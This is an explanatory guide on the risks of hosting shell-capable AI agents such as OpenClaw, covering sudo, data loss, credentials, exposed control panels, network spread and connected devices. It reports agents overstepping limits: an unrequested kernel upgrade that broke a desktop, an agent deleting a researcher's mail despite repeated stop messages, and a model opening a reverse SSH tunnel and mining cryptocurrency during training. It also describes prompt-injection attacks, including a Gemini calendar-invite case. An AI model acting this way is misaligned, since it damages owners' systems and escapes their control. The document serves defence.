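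By then he had walked away and forgotten about it. When he returned ten minutes later, the agent had inspected the desktop and started upgrading its software, including the Linux kernel. The upgrade was slow, so the agent investigated the delay. The upgrade eventually succeeded, but the new kernel still wasn't in place, and the agent edited the settings of the bootloader, the program that loads the kernel at startup. It then rebooted the desktop, which failed to start.

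Shlegeris wrote that after the bootloader edit he was "amused enough to just let it continue". He chose to watch when he could have interrupted the agent, so the case is weak evidence of what happens when an owner is trying to prevent harm. It better shows how an agent can finish its task and then start another, in this case an upgrade nobody had asked for. Each later step was a fairly ordinary response to the problem before it, much like what a hurried administrator might do.

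The agent was able to break the computer because it had sudo. On an account without sudo, it could still have logged in and looked around, but the upgrade and the bootloader edit would both have failed.

A fault like this is usually repairable. The owner's files are still on the disk, and Linux often keeps an older kernel that the owner can select at startup. Otherwise, someone can start the computer from a USB stick and correct the bootloader settings. The agent can't make these repairs while the machine is down, so a person with a keyboard and some idea of what went wrong has to go to the device. If the repair fails, reinstalling the operating system normally gets the computer running again.

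If a malicious skill may have run as root, the owner should reinstall the system even if everything appears to work. The skill could have changed the tools the owner would use to look for it, so removing the suspicious files isn't enough. A saved snapshot can make the rebuild quicker, provided it dates from before the intrusion.

### Data that no reinstall brings back

An owner can download a lost operating system again, but may be able to recover a photo collection or a half-finished book only from the most recent backup that the agent couldn't reach. An agent can also erase a backup drive that is always plugged in and writable, as the deletion example showed.

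Recovery software can sometimes retrieve deleted files if nothing has been written to the disk since, but modern solid-state drives often clear deleted data soon after deletion. An agent that keeps working after its mistake makes recovery even less likely, because the new files it writes can overwrite the deleted data.

An agent can cause this kind of loss without sudo, and sudo widens it. With root access, the agent can also delete other users' files, format drives its own account couldn't write to, and delete backups the system keeps on the same disk. But for someone who uses a computer alone and keeps everything under one account, most of the irreplaceable data was already exposed.

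### Hardware that needs replacing

Software rarely destroys hardware, and even root should not be able to. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) describes an exception in a widely used Supermicro server board. Like many servers, it has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators manage the machine even when its main processor is off. Software with root on the main system could use this controller to change the processor's supply voltage enough to destroy the processor.

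Chen and Oswald raised an Intel Xeon processor's voltage well above its specified maximum, which permanently destroyed the processor within seconds and left the server unable to start. They repeated the result on a second, identical processor, then stopped for environmental and financial reasons. The attack required neither physical access to the server nor the controller's password.

The attack required a vulnerable board. Chen and Oswald reported the problem to Supermicro in April 2022, and the company acknowledged it and began looking into fixes for its 11th-generation products. To their knowledge, the 12th generation is not vulnerable. Intel examined its own server boards and did not find them vulnerable. A Mac mini or Raspberry Pi has no management controller of this kind, so the result doesn't apply to the devices most people buy for an agent.

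An agent is also very unlikely to do this by accident, since the attack took detailed knowledge of one board's design. Chen and Oswald had in mind a criminal who gains root and threatens to destroy the processor unless the owner pays. The attack is a reason to check an old server's board model and firmware before putting an agent on it.

A bad firmware update is a more plausible accident. Firmware is the software stored in a device's own chips. *PMFault* cites earlier work by the security company Eclypsium showing that corrupted controller firmware can stop a Supermicro server from starting. On the board that Chen and Oswald studied, root was enough to install new controller firmware. The controller keeps that firmware on a separate chip, so reinstalling the operating system wouldn't remove a malicious version. An owner who can't restore the firmware may have to replace the board, even though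 nothing has burned out.

Hardware damage comes last in this order because fixing it means buying a new part, but it isn't always the worst loss. Many people would pay more to recover a month of work than to replace a dead Raspberry Pi.

### When an ordinary account already holds the valuables

One objection is that an ordinary account can already destroy what its owner cares about most, and that withholding sudo mainly protects an operating system anyone can download for free.

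On an everyday computer, the objection is largely right. The mistaken deletion destroyed the same photos with and without sudo. If the agent runs under its owner's account, removing sudo may save an afternoon of reinstalling, but the agent can still reach the owner's documents and saved credentials, which could let it do harm elsewhere. Lack of root access is therefore a poor reason to feel comfortable about an agent on a personal laptop.

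On an empty device, a mistaken deletion from an ordinary account destroys only the agent's own work. A mistake made as root can also break the operating system, but reinstalling it is a small job. If accidents were the only concern, the owner of an empty Raspberry Pi could reasonably grant sudo and accept an occasional reinstall.

The better reason to withhold sudo on such a device is that root can change the device's own protective settings. An agent with root could remove a memory limit that keeps it from freezing the machine, or a firewall rule that stops it from contacting other computers in the house. It might do this just to fix a failed connection.

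Sudo also lets an agent alter the system's logs, which an ordinary account can't change. After a suspicious night, the owner may want a record that the agent couldn't alter. The agent's own transcript is unreliable for this, because two of the three programs that Li and colleagues tested could rewrite theirs when approvals were bypassed. System logs normally record logins and uses of sudo rather than every command, so even unaltered logs might show that something happened without showing exactly what.

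How much risk sudo adds on an empty device therefore depends on where the protections are. If the firewall is on the router and the logs go to another machine, root on the device can't directly change either, so granting sudo adds less risk. If all the protections are on the device, an agent with sudo can turn them off. Many owners could instead install the necessary software themselves and run the agent from an account without sudo, but they would have to step in whenever it needs another package.

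The device also may not stay empty. An assistant that runs for months accumulates notes, drafts and files its owner has sent, and some of them may exist nowhere else. An ordinary account can delete these even without sudo, so the objection regains some force as the device fills up.

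## Why an everyday computer is the wrong host

An everyday computer already holds years of important files when an agent is installed, whereas a device bought for the agent accumulates them slowly. The owner of an everyday computer is also logged in to a bank, a mailbox and perhaps an employer's systems. An agent that runs under the owner's account can use nearly all of these files and logins without sudo.

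Disk encryption and a login screen protect data if a locked laptop is stolen, but they don't protect it from an agent, which runs while the disk is readable and the accounts are open. A good backup limits the loss of files, but it can't make a copied password secret again.

### What each item opens elsewhere

| On the computer | What it opens elsewhere | How the owner closes it again |
|---|---|---|
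| Logged-in browser sessions | Shops, social networks, work systems and sometimes a bank, often with no further login | Sign out of all sessions at each service |
| SSH keys | Other computers, rented servers and code repositories | Remove the matching public key from everything that accepts it |
| Cloud tokens | Servers, stored data and anything else billed to the account | Revoke each token at the provider |
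| Password manager | Every account in it, if it is unlocked or the agent can query it | Change every password it held |
| Mail | The correspondence, plus any account that sends password-reset links there | Sign out other sessions, change the password, then check the other accounts |
| Family or client files | Little directly, though a scanned passport helps someone impersonate its holder | Not possible once someone has copied them |

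An exposed mailbox puts the owner's other accounts at risk, as well as the messages in it. Someone who can read the mailbox can ask an online shop to reset the owner's password, open the emailed link and choose a new one. A second login step blocks this at some services, unless the code also comes by email.

A browser session can be more useful to an intruder than a password, because the owner has already completed the second login step. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* warns that the model can access any account logged in on the browser profile it uses. It advises owners to give the agent a profile separate from their everyday one, if possible without sync or a password manager. Yet the setup for connecting OpenClaw to a personal Chrome browser through its extension recommends sharing all ordinary tabs rather than a selected group.

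These connections also let a mistake do more damage. One agent in Anthropic's log responded to a login error by searching settings files for other credentials, and a search like that is likely to find some on an everyday computer. Buck Shlegeris's agent ran on his laptop but broke his desktop, which it had entered with an SSH key.

### How many credentials a machine holds

In November 2025, the attackers behind Shai-Hulud 2, a supply-chain attack on software developers, copied stolen credentials into GitHub repositories. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, found 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 machines. According to SC Media, 3,760 of the secrets, about one in nine, still worked when GitGuardian analysed them.

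The Hacker News (2026) reported that each live secret appeared in an average of eight places on the same machine, including the shell's command history, editor settings, cached tokens and `.env` files, where programmers keep a project's keys. An owner who tries to delete secrets before installing an agent will therefore probably miss some copies. Revoking old keys is more reliable than trying to find every copy.

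GitGuardian found more than 10 secrets on 44% of the machines and more than 100 on 5%. It presents the data as showing how many secrets a typical developer's workstation holds, but 59% of the machines were build servers, which assemble and test software automatically, and the figures don't separate them from personal computers. The counts per machine must also include repeats, either copies on one machine or secrets that several machines share, because 405 machines with over 100 each would hold more than 40,500, and the total was 33,185.

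The data show that developers' machines can hold many working credentials, but don't give a good figure for one laptop. A family computer probably has few such secrets, but its browser sessions and mailbox are enough to get into most of a household's accounts.

### Microsoft's advice

In February 2026, Microsoft advised treating OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and judged it unsuitable for a standard personal or work computer. OpenClaw's behavior can change whenever it loads a skill or reads an email, whereas an ordinary program does what its developer wrote, at least until the next update. OpenClaw also acts through accounts that stay logged in, so if it takes in malicious content, an attacker may be able to use those accounts immediately.

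Microsoft sets out minimum precautions for organisations that still want to evaluate OpenClaw. The agent should run in a dedicated virtual machine or on a separate physical device that nobody uses for daily work. It should use accounts and tokens created only for it, without special privileges, and have access only to non-sensitive data. Microsoft also recommends replacing the credentials regularly and checking the agent's saved instructions for rules that nobody remembers adding.

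Backups can also expose the agent's credentials. Microsoft notes that a copy of OpenClaw's `workspace` folder preserves the agent's work without its credentials, while a copy of the whole `.openclaw` folder includes the tokens. The full copy makes a rebuild easier, but it also gives an attacker another place to steal the tokens from.

Microsoft sells security software, and much of its post explains how to apply the advice with its own products. But OpenClaw similarly recommends running an agent shared by a company team on a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container with its own browser profile and accounts. OpenClaw has changed since February, but its current trust model still lets commands run without approval by default, so the main reasons for the advice remain.

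### A foothold in the employer's systems

On a work computer, the losses can extend to the employer. *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, by McKerchar, chief information security officer of the security company Sophos, describes this risk. A work device and its accounts already have privileges in the company's systems. An attacker who takes over the agent gets those privileges and can use them to look for more.

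Two standard defences help less than usual when an agent runs on an everyday computer. Multifactor authentication asks for a code or a fingerprint as well as a password at login, but the agent is already logged in. Dividing the company network into segments keeps outsiders away from sensitive systems, but the agent is on a device that the firewall already lets through.

McKerchar notes that OpenClaw has a skill for 1Password, a popular password manager, and suggests that an attacker might email the agent and ask it to reply with the contents of the password manager. He argues that anyone who can message an agent effectively has its permissions. That claim is too strong for the best current models, which resisted nearly all the fixed attacks in the test Anthropic commissioned. But an attacker can send many emails, and one success on a work computer may be enough to do serious damage.

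McKerchar considers OpenClaw safe only in a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data. He also warns that staff often ignore a ban on new tools if the company offers no alternative. Such a ban could lead staff to run agents on ordinary work laptops without the security team's knowledge.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Moving the agent to its own computer does little to protect data stored online. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini. On 23 February 2026, she posted that it had begun deleting email from her real inbox and that she couldn't stop it from her phone.

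Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's account of what happened. The agent had worked well for weeks on what she called a toy inbox. She then asked it to check her real one and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense the conversation, and Yue said her instruction to wait was lost when it did. Tom's Hardware adds that she was already having the agent archive old email from other accounts. If so, it may have returned to that task, for which it still had instructions.

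According to Verkkouutiset's *Metan johtaja liitti tekoälyagentin sähköpostiinsa*, the agent announced that it would trash everything from before 15 February. Yue replied "do not do that", then "stop, don't do anything" and finally "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

Reports of the damage vary. Goldman (2026) wrote in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central reported hundreds of deleted emails and Verkkouutiset more than 200, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempted deletion. The smaller numbers are more plausible because Yue interrupted the agent. The agent also archived some of the messages, and most mail services keep trashed messages for a few weeks, so the permanent loss may have been small.

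These reports rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* notes that she never sent the word "stop" on its own, which reportedly makes OpenClaw abort its work, and acknowledges that the story might not be real. But a safety researcher has little to gain from inventing such an embarrassing mistake. Her explanation of the cause is less certain. She had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, and said she might have missed something.

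The Mac mini kept the agent away from the files on Yue's other computers, but the mail at risk was on her provider's servers, and the agent had permission to change it. She had asked only for suggestions, which required only permission to read. If she had given the agent read-only access, the mail service would have refused every deletion, even after the agent lost her instruction. Depending on how she had connected the mailbox, she might also have been able to cut off the agent's access from her phone through the mail provider.

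Afterwards, the agent apologised and told Yue it had saved a rule to its memory requiring explicit approval before it acts, but the model can fail to follow a saved rule too.

The agent can also do harm by sending messages. Root.cz's *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě* reports, second-hand, that OpenClaw sent more than 500 messages to software engineer Chris Boyd, his wife and random contacts after he connected it to iMessage, Apple's messaging service.

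### How a new device fills with credentials

An owner can add their personal accounts to a new device almost without noticing. A Mac asks for an Apple account during setup, and if the owner enters their usual one, their messages, photos and saved passwords may soon be on the machine. OpenClaw advises against signing in to personal Apple or Google accounts on a machine that runs a company agent, and the same precaution makes sense at home.

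The agent adds its own credentials to those already on the computer. OpenClaw stores them in documented locations, and they include login data for WhatsApp, tokens for Slack and Telegram, keys for the model provider and sessions with other online services. OpenClaw also keeps transcripts, which can include passwords that the owner pasted into the chat.

Auth0, which sells login software, criticizes OpenClaw for storing tokens in a single file available to every skill, so that a calendar skill has the same access as one that steals GitHub tokens. OpenClaw's current documentation describes several files and databases instead, but a malicious skill with an unrestricted shell can still read all of them if they belong to the account it runs under.

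### The case for giving the agent real accounts

An obvious objection is that an agent isn't much use without its owner's accounts. Ahmed (2026) notes in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that OpenClaw's website opens with the promise "Clears your inbox, sends emails, manages your calendar, checks you in for flights." The first of these tasks is hard to do without access to the owner's email.

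Goldman gives an example of what access makes possible. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, asked an agent to have his clothes picked up for dry cleaning. It arranged the pickup by email, watched a doorbell camera to confirm that the cleaner had come, and told Greenstein the job was done. Without email or the camera, an agent could have done little more than find the cleaner's phone number.

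Even McKerchar largely accepts the objection. He doubts that organisations with deep security experience can make OpenClaw safe "while still retaining any productivity value".

I think that concedes too much.

The cleaner would presumably have answered an email from the agent's own address just as readily, so the agent needed Greenstein's account only for the camera. Other jobs need no personal account. Yoav Shoham, co-founder of AI21 Labs, suggested to Goldman that an agent could read 10,000 websites overnight and report anything interesting. The objection is strongest for tasks like Yue's, where the owner wants help with the account itself.

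### Partial remedies

The agent can have its own email address, and the owner can share a calendar with it. OpenClaw suggests a separate phone number for messaging apps, so the agent can't see the owner's private conversations. An agent set up this way can't empty the owner's mailbox or message everyone in their address book. It can still reveal anything the owner has told it, and people who know whose agent it is may treat its promises as the owner's. For shared chats, Auth0 recommends a second bot with no access to personal accounts, files or memory.

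Sharing one folder from an online storage service lets the agent work on a few documents without seeing the rest. But if the folder syncs, a file deleted on the agent's device also disappears from the owner's laptop. The owner can usually recover it if the service keeps old versions. A more awkward problem is that a compromised agent could put a malicious document in the folder, which the owner might then open on the everyday computer. It could also leak any client files stored there.

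If the owner forwards selected messages to the agent's address, the agent can't delete the originals or reply from the owner's account. Forwarding by hand is safest but tedious. An automatic rule that forwards everything also sends password-reset links, which could let an attacker who controls the agent take over other accounts. A narrower rule, such as forwarding anything with "invoice" in the subject, is better, but a stranger can put that word in a subject line. Forwarded messages can still contain prompt injections.

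Read-only access would have prevented the deletions in Yue's case, but it doesn't keep the mail private. McKerchar describes a combination known as the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Even a read-only mailbox supplies the first two, and an agent with a shell and an internet connection can send the data elsewhere. The agent can also read password-reset links, so the owner should move account recovery to an address it can't see.

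OpenClaw suggests using a separate agent without tools to read untrusted material and summarize it for the main agent. That agent can't run a command it finds in an email, but it might repeat the instruction in its summary, which the main agent would then read.

None of these remedies lets an agent tidy the owner's real inbox by itself. The owner can give it read-only access and have it propose deletions, then either delete the messages personally or briefly grant the agent permission to make changes. Microsoft recommends short-lived tokens, which limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. They protect less against mistakes, because an agent can empty an inbox within an hour.

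## How damage spreads from the device to the local network

An agent with its own computer and accounts usually still shares a network with the other devices in the building. Most homes and many small offices have a flat network, on which any device can contact any other without a firewall in between.

Many devices on such a network also trust local traffic. A printer typically accepts a job from any computer in the house, a TV plays whatever a phone sends it, and a router offers its settings page to local devices but not to the internet. This is convenient and works tolerably well while every device does what the household wants, but a shell agent may be acting on a stranger's instructions or a bad guess of its own.

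Someone on the internet can take over the agent's device. Harm can also spread from that device to others on the local network, or beyond the network if the device attacks other people's systems, sends spam or leaks data from the owner's internet address.

### Control panels open to the internet

OpenClaw's gateway has a web control panel where the owner can chat with the agent and change its settings. The panel accepts only local connections by default, but some owners override this, deliberately or by mistake. A stranger who gets into the panel then controls an agent that already has a shell and credentials.

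MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, describes a case from 25 January in which a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw panels exposed on the internet. The researcher read credentials for connected applications in OpenClaw's configuration file, then used the chat window to make an agent run its skills, which led to root access inside the agent's container. The panel accepts instructions directly, so the researcher did not need to hide one in a web page.

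Published counts of exposed OpenClaw instances (running copies of the software) vary widely. All of them come from companies that contact many internet addresses and check whether each reply looks like OpenClaw, but the companies use different tests. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for pages titled with either of the project's two earlier names, so it would have missed any panel already using the name OpenClaw, which was then a day old. The security ratings company SecurityScorecard recognised panels mainly by the small icon that a browser shows beside a page's title, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, which checked the company's claims against OpenClaw's code.

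Two later counts used Censys's data. According to Claw Times, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran a live search during an interview with VentureBeat. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) counted only hosts that had answered a scan within about a day.

| Date in 2026 | Exposed instances | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys |
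| 9 February | 40,214, at 28,663 addresses | SecurityScorecard, in its report |
| 9 to 12 February | More than 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, according to news reports |
| Late March | Almost 500,000 | Maor, searching Censys |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts, searching Censys |

The best-known count of exposed OpenClaw instances, 135,000, is not among the main statistics in SecurityScorecard's report. The Register's *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* gave the figure "as of this writing" in covering the report. Penligent's *Over 220,000 OpenClaw Instances Exposed to the Internet* treats it as a reading from SecurityScorecard's public dashboard, which refreshed every 15 minutes. SecurityScorecard's own summary, *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, reports more than 40,000 instances in the first 24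 hours of scanning and says the number kept growing.

New installations are unlikely to have tripled the total in a day. A later set of SecurityScorecard's figures, which HEAL Security republished, lists 42,900 addresses. If that count corresponds to the 135,000 instances, the average number of instances per address rose from 1.4 to 3.1. The scan had probably started to find or count more instances at each address.

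The late-March figures are even further apart. Maor and CyberDesserts used the same company's data within days of each other, but one counted about eight times as many instances as the other. CyberDesserts published its search terms, so its number is easier to check. Its conclusion that exposure fell by about 53% from February's 135,000 is less reliable, because the two counts came from different scanners. About 40,000 for early February and 63,000 for the end of March are reasonable figures to use, but not as evidence of a trend.

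### What an exposed panel does and doesn't prove

An exposed instance has not necessarily been broken into. Censys found that most of the panels it could see still required a token, which works like a password. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 instances as open to remote code execution, so an attacker could run programs on them. Estimates of the vulnerable share are too inconsistent to rely on. SecurityScorecard's count is 32% of the 40,214 exposed instances it found, but its later summary gives 35.4%, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported that 63% were vulnerable.

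Reports also disagree about whose fault the exposure was. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, wrote that OpenClaw accepts connections from every network by default. The code check found this true of one Docker setup, but found that the ordinary installation accepts only local connections by default and that the current gateway won't start with wider access unless the owner has set a token or password. The check is openly pro-OpenClaw, but Censys describes the same local-only default. Older versions may have been less strict, and 78% of the instances in SecurityScorecard's report still had one of the project's earlier names.

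Most of these instances were probably on rented servers rather than in people's homes. In SecurityScorecard's data, Alibaba Cloud hosted 45% and DigitalOcean another 24.5%. A rented server usually has its own public address. ClawKit notes that the control port isn't reachable from the internet behind a home router, so a Mac mini at home is unlikely to appear in the counts unless its owner changed the router's settings.

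Attackers look for the port. CyberDesserts cites 9,993 addresses that probed it on 31 March, of which the monitoring company GreyNoise classed 3,282 as malicious, though other software uses the same port. *Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026) reports probes that named OpenClaw, starting on 10 March and apparently all from one address. This is modest evidence of interest in OpenClaw specifically, but attackers will probably find an open panel with a weak password before long.

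### What a private network keeps out

A home router gives each device a private address, such as 192.168.1.20, and presents a single public address to the internet. Connections from the internet that no device inside requested normally stop at the router, but a private address doesn't prevent one device in the house from contacting another.

A virtual private network (VPN) has the same limitation. Owners who want to use their agent while travelling are often advised to connect through a VPN instead of opening the panel to everyone. This helps keep strangers out, but by default all the devices on the VPN may be able to contact one another. Cloudflare's *Peer-to-peer connectivity* describes a service that links a phone and a laptop wherever they are, by giving each enrolled device a virtual address. Enrolling the agent's Raspberry Pi alongside a work laptop puts them on the same virtual network,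 even if the laptop is in another city. The owner can usually restrict contact between them, but only by writing access rules.

The same confusion arises in the cloud. Fly.io, a hosting company, offers a coding agent called Phoenix.new that gets a fresh virtual machine and a root shell for each session. sysdesign-wiki's *Agent with root shell* explains that this is appealing because the machine is disposable, so the agent can install or break anything.

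A company might run an agent on such a machine and keep its customer database in the same Fly.io organisation. According to Fly.io's *Private Networking*, all the apps in an organisation share a private network by default. Each app can find the others by name, and a single lookup returns a list of them. Outsiders can't get into the network, but the agent's machine is already inside. It can contact the database, and if the session also holds the database password, the agent can delete customer records that throwing the machine away won't bring back.

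sysdesign-wiki gives the same warning, that root on the virtual machine comes with whatever network access the machine has. Fly.io customers can avoid the problem by creating a separate private network for the agent. Some hosts draw more of the lines in advance. Railway keeps production and staging environments on separate private networks, although services within one environment can still contact each other.

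### One agent among 14 other devices

Suppose a household puts its agent on a Raspberry Pi and has 14 other devices, including the router. On a flat network, the Pi can contact all 14. If the household moves the Pi to its own network segment and the firewall blocks traffic from there to the rest of the house, the router is the only one of the 14 that the Pi can still contact.

| Other devices | Flat network | Alone in a segment |
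|---|---|---|
| Two laptops, two phones and a tablet | 5 | 0 |
| Storage drive and printer | 2 | 0 |
| TV, games console and speaker | 3 | 0 |
| Doorbell camera, thermostat and lighting hub | 3 | 0 |
| Router | 1, including its settings page | 1, only to get online |
| Total the Pi can contact | 14 | 1 |

If the household later lets the Pi use the printer, the total rises to two. The segment also protects the Pi from the other household devices if the firewall blocks traffic both ways. On the flat network, an infected TV could try to get into the agent's control panel if the owner had opened the panel to the local network, as the Docker setup does.

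The Pi can't necessarily control every device it can contact. A well-maintained laptop, for example, will probably refuse its connection. But the count of 14 can also be too low. If the Pi gets into a laptop that holds a key to an office server, it can reach that server too. Neither arrangement limits what the Pi can contact on the internet, so it could still adjust the thermostat through the manufacturer's website if it had the owner's login.

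### How harm reaches the neighbours

The storage drive is often the most valuable of these devices, because it may hold the household's only backups. Many owners set it up to appear as an ordinary folder on each computer, so an agent that mistakenly deletes files on the Pi can erase the drive's files too.

An agent on the local network can open the router's settings page, and many owners never change the default password. The router normally tells every other device in the household where to look up website addresses, so someone who changes that setting can send the laptops and phones to false sites. Browsers will detect many of the fakes, but not every app checks as carefully.

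Office printers often store copies of scanned documents and a password for the folder or mailbox where they send scans. They also tend to go years without an update.

Stored keys, like the one Buck Shlegeris's agent used, make it easier to move between computers, which security specialists call lateral movement. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested QClaw, one of the variants, with 205 attacks in 13 categories, including lateral movement. Of these attacks, 113 (55.1%) succeeded. The success rate was 85.7% for obtaining credentials and 66.7% for lateral movement, which succeeded partly through standard tools for copying files and scheduling jobs on other machines.

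The testers chose the attacks, so these rates don't show how often an agent would attack other devices on its network in normal use. Each rate is also based on few attempts, because there were so many categories. But the attacks relied on tools that administrators use every day, and removing those tools would make an agent much less useful.

Some owners run the agent on a machine that also stores shared files or lets people connect to the network from outside. CyberDesserts found one OpenClaw instance in Malaysia running on a network storage drive, alongside a remote-desktop service and a VPN server. Another, in China, shared a machine with three kinds of VPN service. An agent on such a machine doesn't have to cross the network to reach those files or services.

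A shell agent poses a greater risk to a home network than the untrustworthy devices already on it, such as cheap cameras that never receive updates. Most households survive those cameras, though it makes sense to separate them as well. A camera usually has a narrow job and little software, while a shell agent can install whatever tools a task seems to need, read the error when one approach fails and try another. It may also hold keys to the other machines.

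### Traffic from the owner's address

The devices behind a home router normally share one public IP address, so outsiders can't easily tell the agent's traffic from the rest of the household's. If the agent's device sends spam or attacks a website, mail services may block the address and the internet provider may suspend the connection, which affects everyone in the house. The owner may also have to explain the traffic to an employer or the police.

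A hijacked device is useful to criminals even if it holds no secrets. Jeremy Turner of SecurityScorecard expects someone to assemble exposed OpenClaw instances into a botnet, a large group of computers under an attacker's control, and thinks the instances are attractive for cryptocurrency mining. An intruder could also run jobs on the owner's account with the model provider, and the owner would be charged for them.

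*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team at Alibaba, describes a case of outward harm that involved no intruder. It happened during the training of ROME, an open-source agent model. In one stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempted tasks in sandboxes, a program scored the results, and the team adjusted the model to make successful behaviour more likely.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was calling tools and running code.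 The logs recorded the model starting the actions that caused the traffic.

In one case, the model opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an external address. A firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't stop this, because the connection starts from the inside. Once the tunnel is open, someone at the other end can send commands back through it. The model also used some of the graphics processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither the tunnel nor the mining was part of its tasks or needed to complete them.

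*Let It Flow* calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of training, roughly meaning that the model learned them as means to some other end. The evidence for that is thin, because the logs, as the team describes them, show what the model did but not why. The training data included terminal sessions from developer forums, so the model might have reproduced commands it had seen. The team doesn't say how many episodes were involved, who controlled the outside address or where the mined currency went. The team matched the logs to alerts, which is good evidence that the model's own commands caused the traffic, but nobody outside the team appears to have checked the match.

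The incident also happened during training, when a model tries many unusual actions, whereas an owner at home normally runs a finished model. A new Mac mini is therefore unlikely to start mining on its own. But the model, a malicious skill or an injected instruction could still cause the same actions there, and a home router would usually allow them. The team had a sandbox system designed to restrict each task's network access, but it learned of the problem from a separate firewall that monitored outgoing traffic. Few home routers raise that kind of alert, so a fan running all night might be the only sign an owner notices.

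## What the agent can do to its physical surroundings

A firewall can't stop an agent from controlling hardware wired to its own device. A Raspberry Pi has 40 pins for connecting sensors, switches and motors, and many hobbyists buy the board for these pins. circuit.rocks' *Run OpenClaw*, an article from an electronics shop, recommends the Pi as a contained home for an agent because the owner can "reflash the SD card and start clean" if an experiment goes wrong. It then presents the pins as the main attraction because the agent can use them to flip a relay or drive a motor. But reflashing restores only the software, so it wouldn't undo what the agent did through the pins, such as overheating a room or wetting a floor.

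### From a command to a heater or a lock

A pin supplies too little current to run a heater, but it can operate a relay, an electrically controlled switch that turns a much larger current on and off. For example, the command `pinctrl set 17 op dh` switches on pin 17, which stays on after the command finishes. The agent usually doesn't need sudo for this, because the first account on a standard Raspberry Pi system has permission to use the pins.

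Other equipment takes commands over a USB or serial cable. Many 3D printers accept lines of plain text, one to heat the nozzle and another to move it. Household products usually connect to a hub that controls devices from many manufacturers, so the agent can control them with only a token for the hub.

| Equipment | Access the agent needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relay or motor on a Pi's pins | An account with permission to use the pins | A heater or pump stays on; a motor traps someone's fingers |
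| 3D printer or other workshop machine | Permission to use its USB or serial port | A hot part stays hot; a moving part hits something |
| Heating and air conditioning | A token for the hub, or the owner's login with the manufacturer | A room overheats; pipes freeze in an empty house |
| Door locks, powered windows and garage doors | The same | A burglar gets in; a door closes on someone |
| Water valves, pools and spas | The same, or a relay | A flood, or water hot enough to scald |
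| Cameras and microphones | Permission to use the device, or its login | A recording of people who never agreed to one |
| Robot arm | The software that drives it | A collision, a spill or an injury |

A hub token gives an agent several of these routes at once. ModemGuides' *Run Your Own AI Agent on Your Home Network* (2026) explains how to connect OpenClaw to Home Assistant, a popular free hub, with a single long-lived token. It recommends firewall rules that let the agent contact the hub but not the household's computers. These rules protect the computers, but the hub still passes on the agent's commands, so putting the agent on a separate network segment does little to protect the locks and thermostats the hub controls.

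ModemGuides advises starting with lights and warns that a misread command to a lock or garage door could have real consequences. It also tells owners to confirm that the agent sees only the devices they have exposed to Home Assistant's voice assistant, but this check may not cover everything the agent can reach. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) rejected Home Assistant's interface for language models because it was too limited and excluded administrative tasks, and used the general programming interface instead. A shell agent that holds the token can presumably use that interface too, whatever its home-automation skill displays.

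Those researchers wrote each of their agent's tools by hand, used dummy devices alongside real ones such as a smart light, and left critical devices out of the test home. By contrast, Selora Homes, a smart-home company, reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has an OpenClaw agent called Dobby that runs his lights, heating, shades, pool, spa and security system. According to *Childproofing the Control Plane* (2026), fixed home-automation rules soon accumulate exceptions, while an agent can take account of the time of day and the household's routines. But the owner has to give the agent standing authority over the equipment it controls.

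Pierre-Gilles Leymarie, who founded the home-automation hub Gladys Assistant, was impressed when he connected OpenClaw to it. But in *I Let the OpenClaw AI Control My Smart Home* he advises against installing the agent on the hub's own server. An agent with shell access there might be able to change the hub itself, including any limits the owner has set.

### Gemini and the apartment in Tel Aviv

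The best demonstration in a real home involved an assistant without a general-purpose shell. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested prompt injection against Google's Gemini assistant by putting instructions in calendar invitations. They used their own accounts and, according to BGR's *Hackers Used An Infected Calendar Invite To Hack Gemini*, an apartment in Tel Aviv. After the account's owner used Gemini to check the calendar, the assistant opened the apartment's windows and turned on the boiler and lights. In another test, it started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user.

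The researchers rated the safety impact of the open windows as severe, because a burglar could climb in, and rated the boiler and the lights as only moderate. The boiler's rating makes sense if it has its own thermostat, as household boilers normally do. The researchers also noted that someone who is away might not notice a running boiler for hours or days.

The overall risk rating, which combines harm with likelihood, was critical for the windows and the video call, and high for the boiler and the lights. Likelihood here means how easy an attack is to carry out, so a critical rating doesn't mean that criminals have used the attack.

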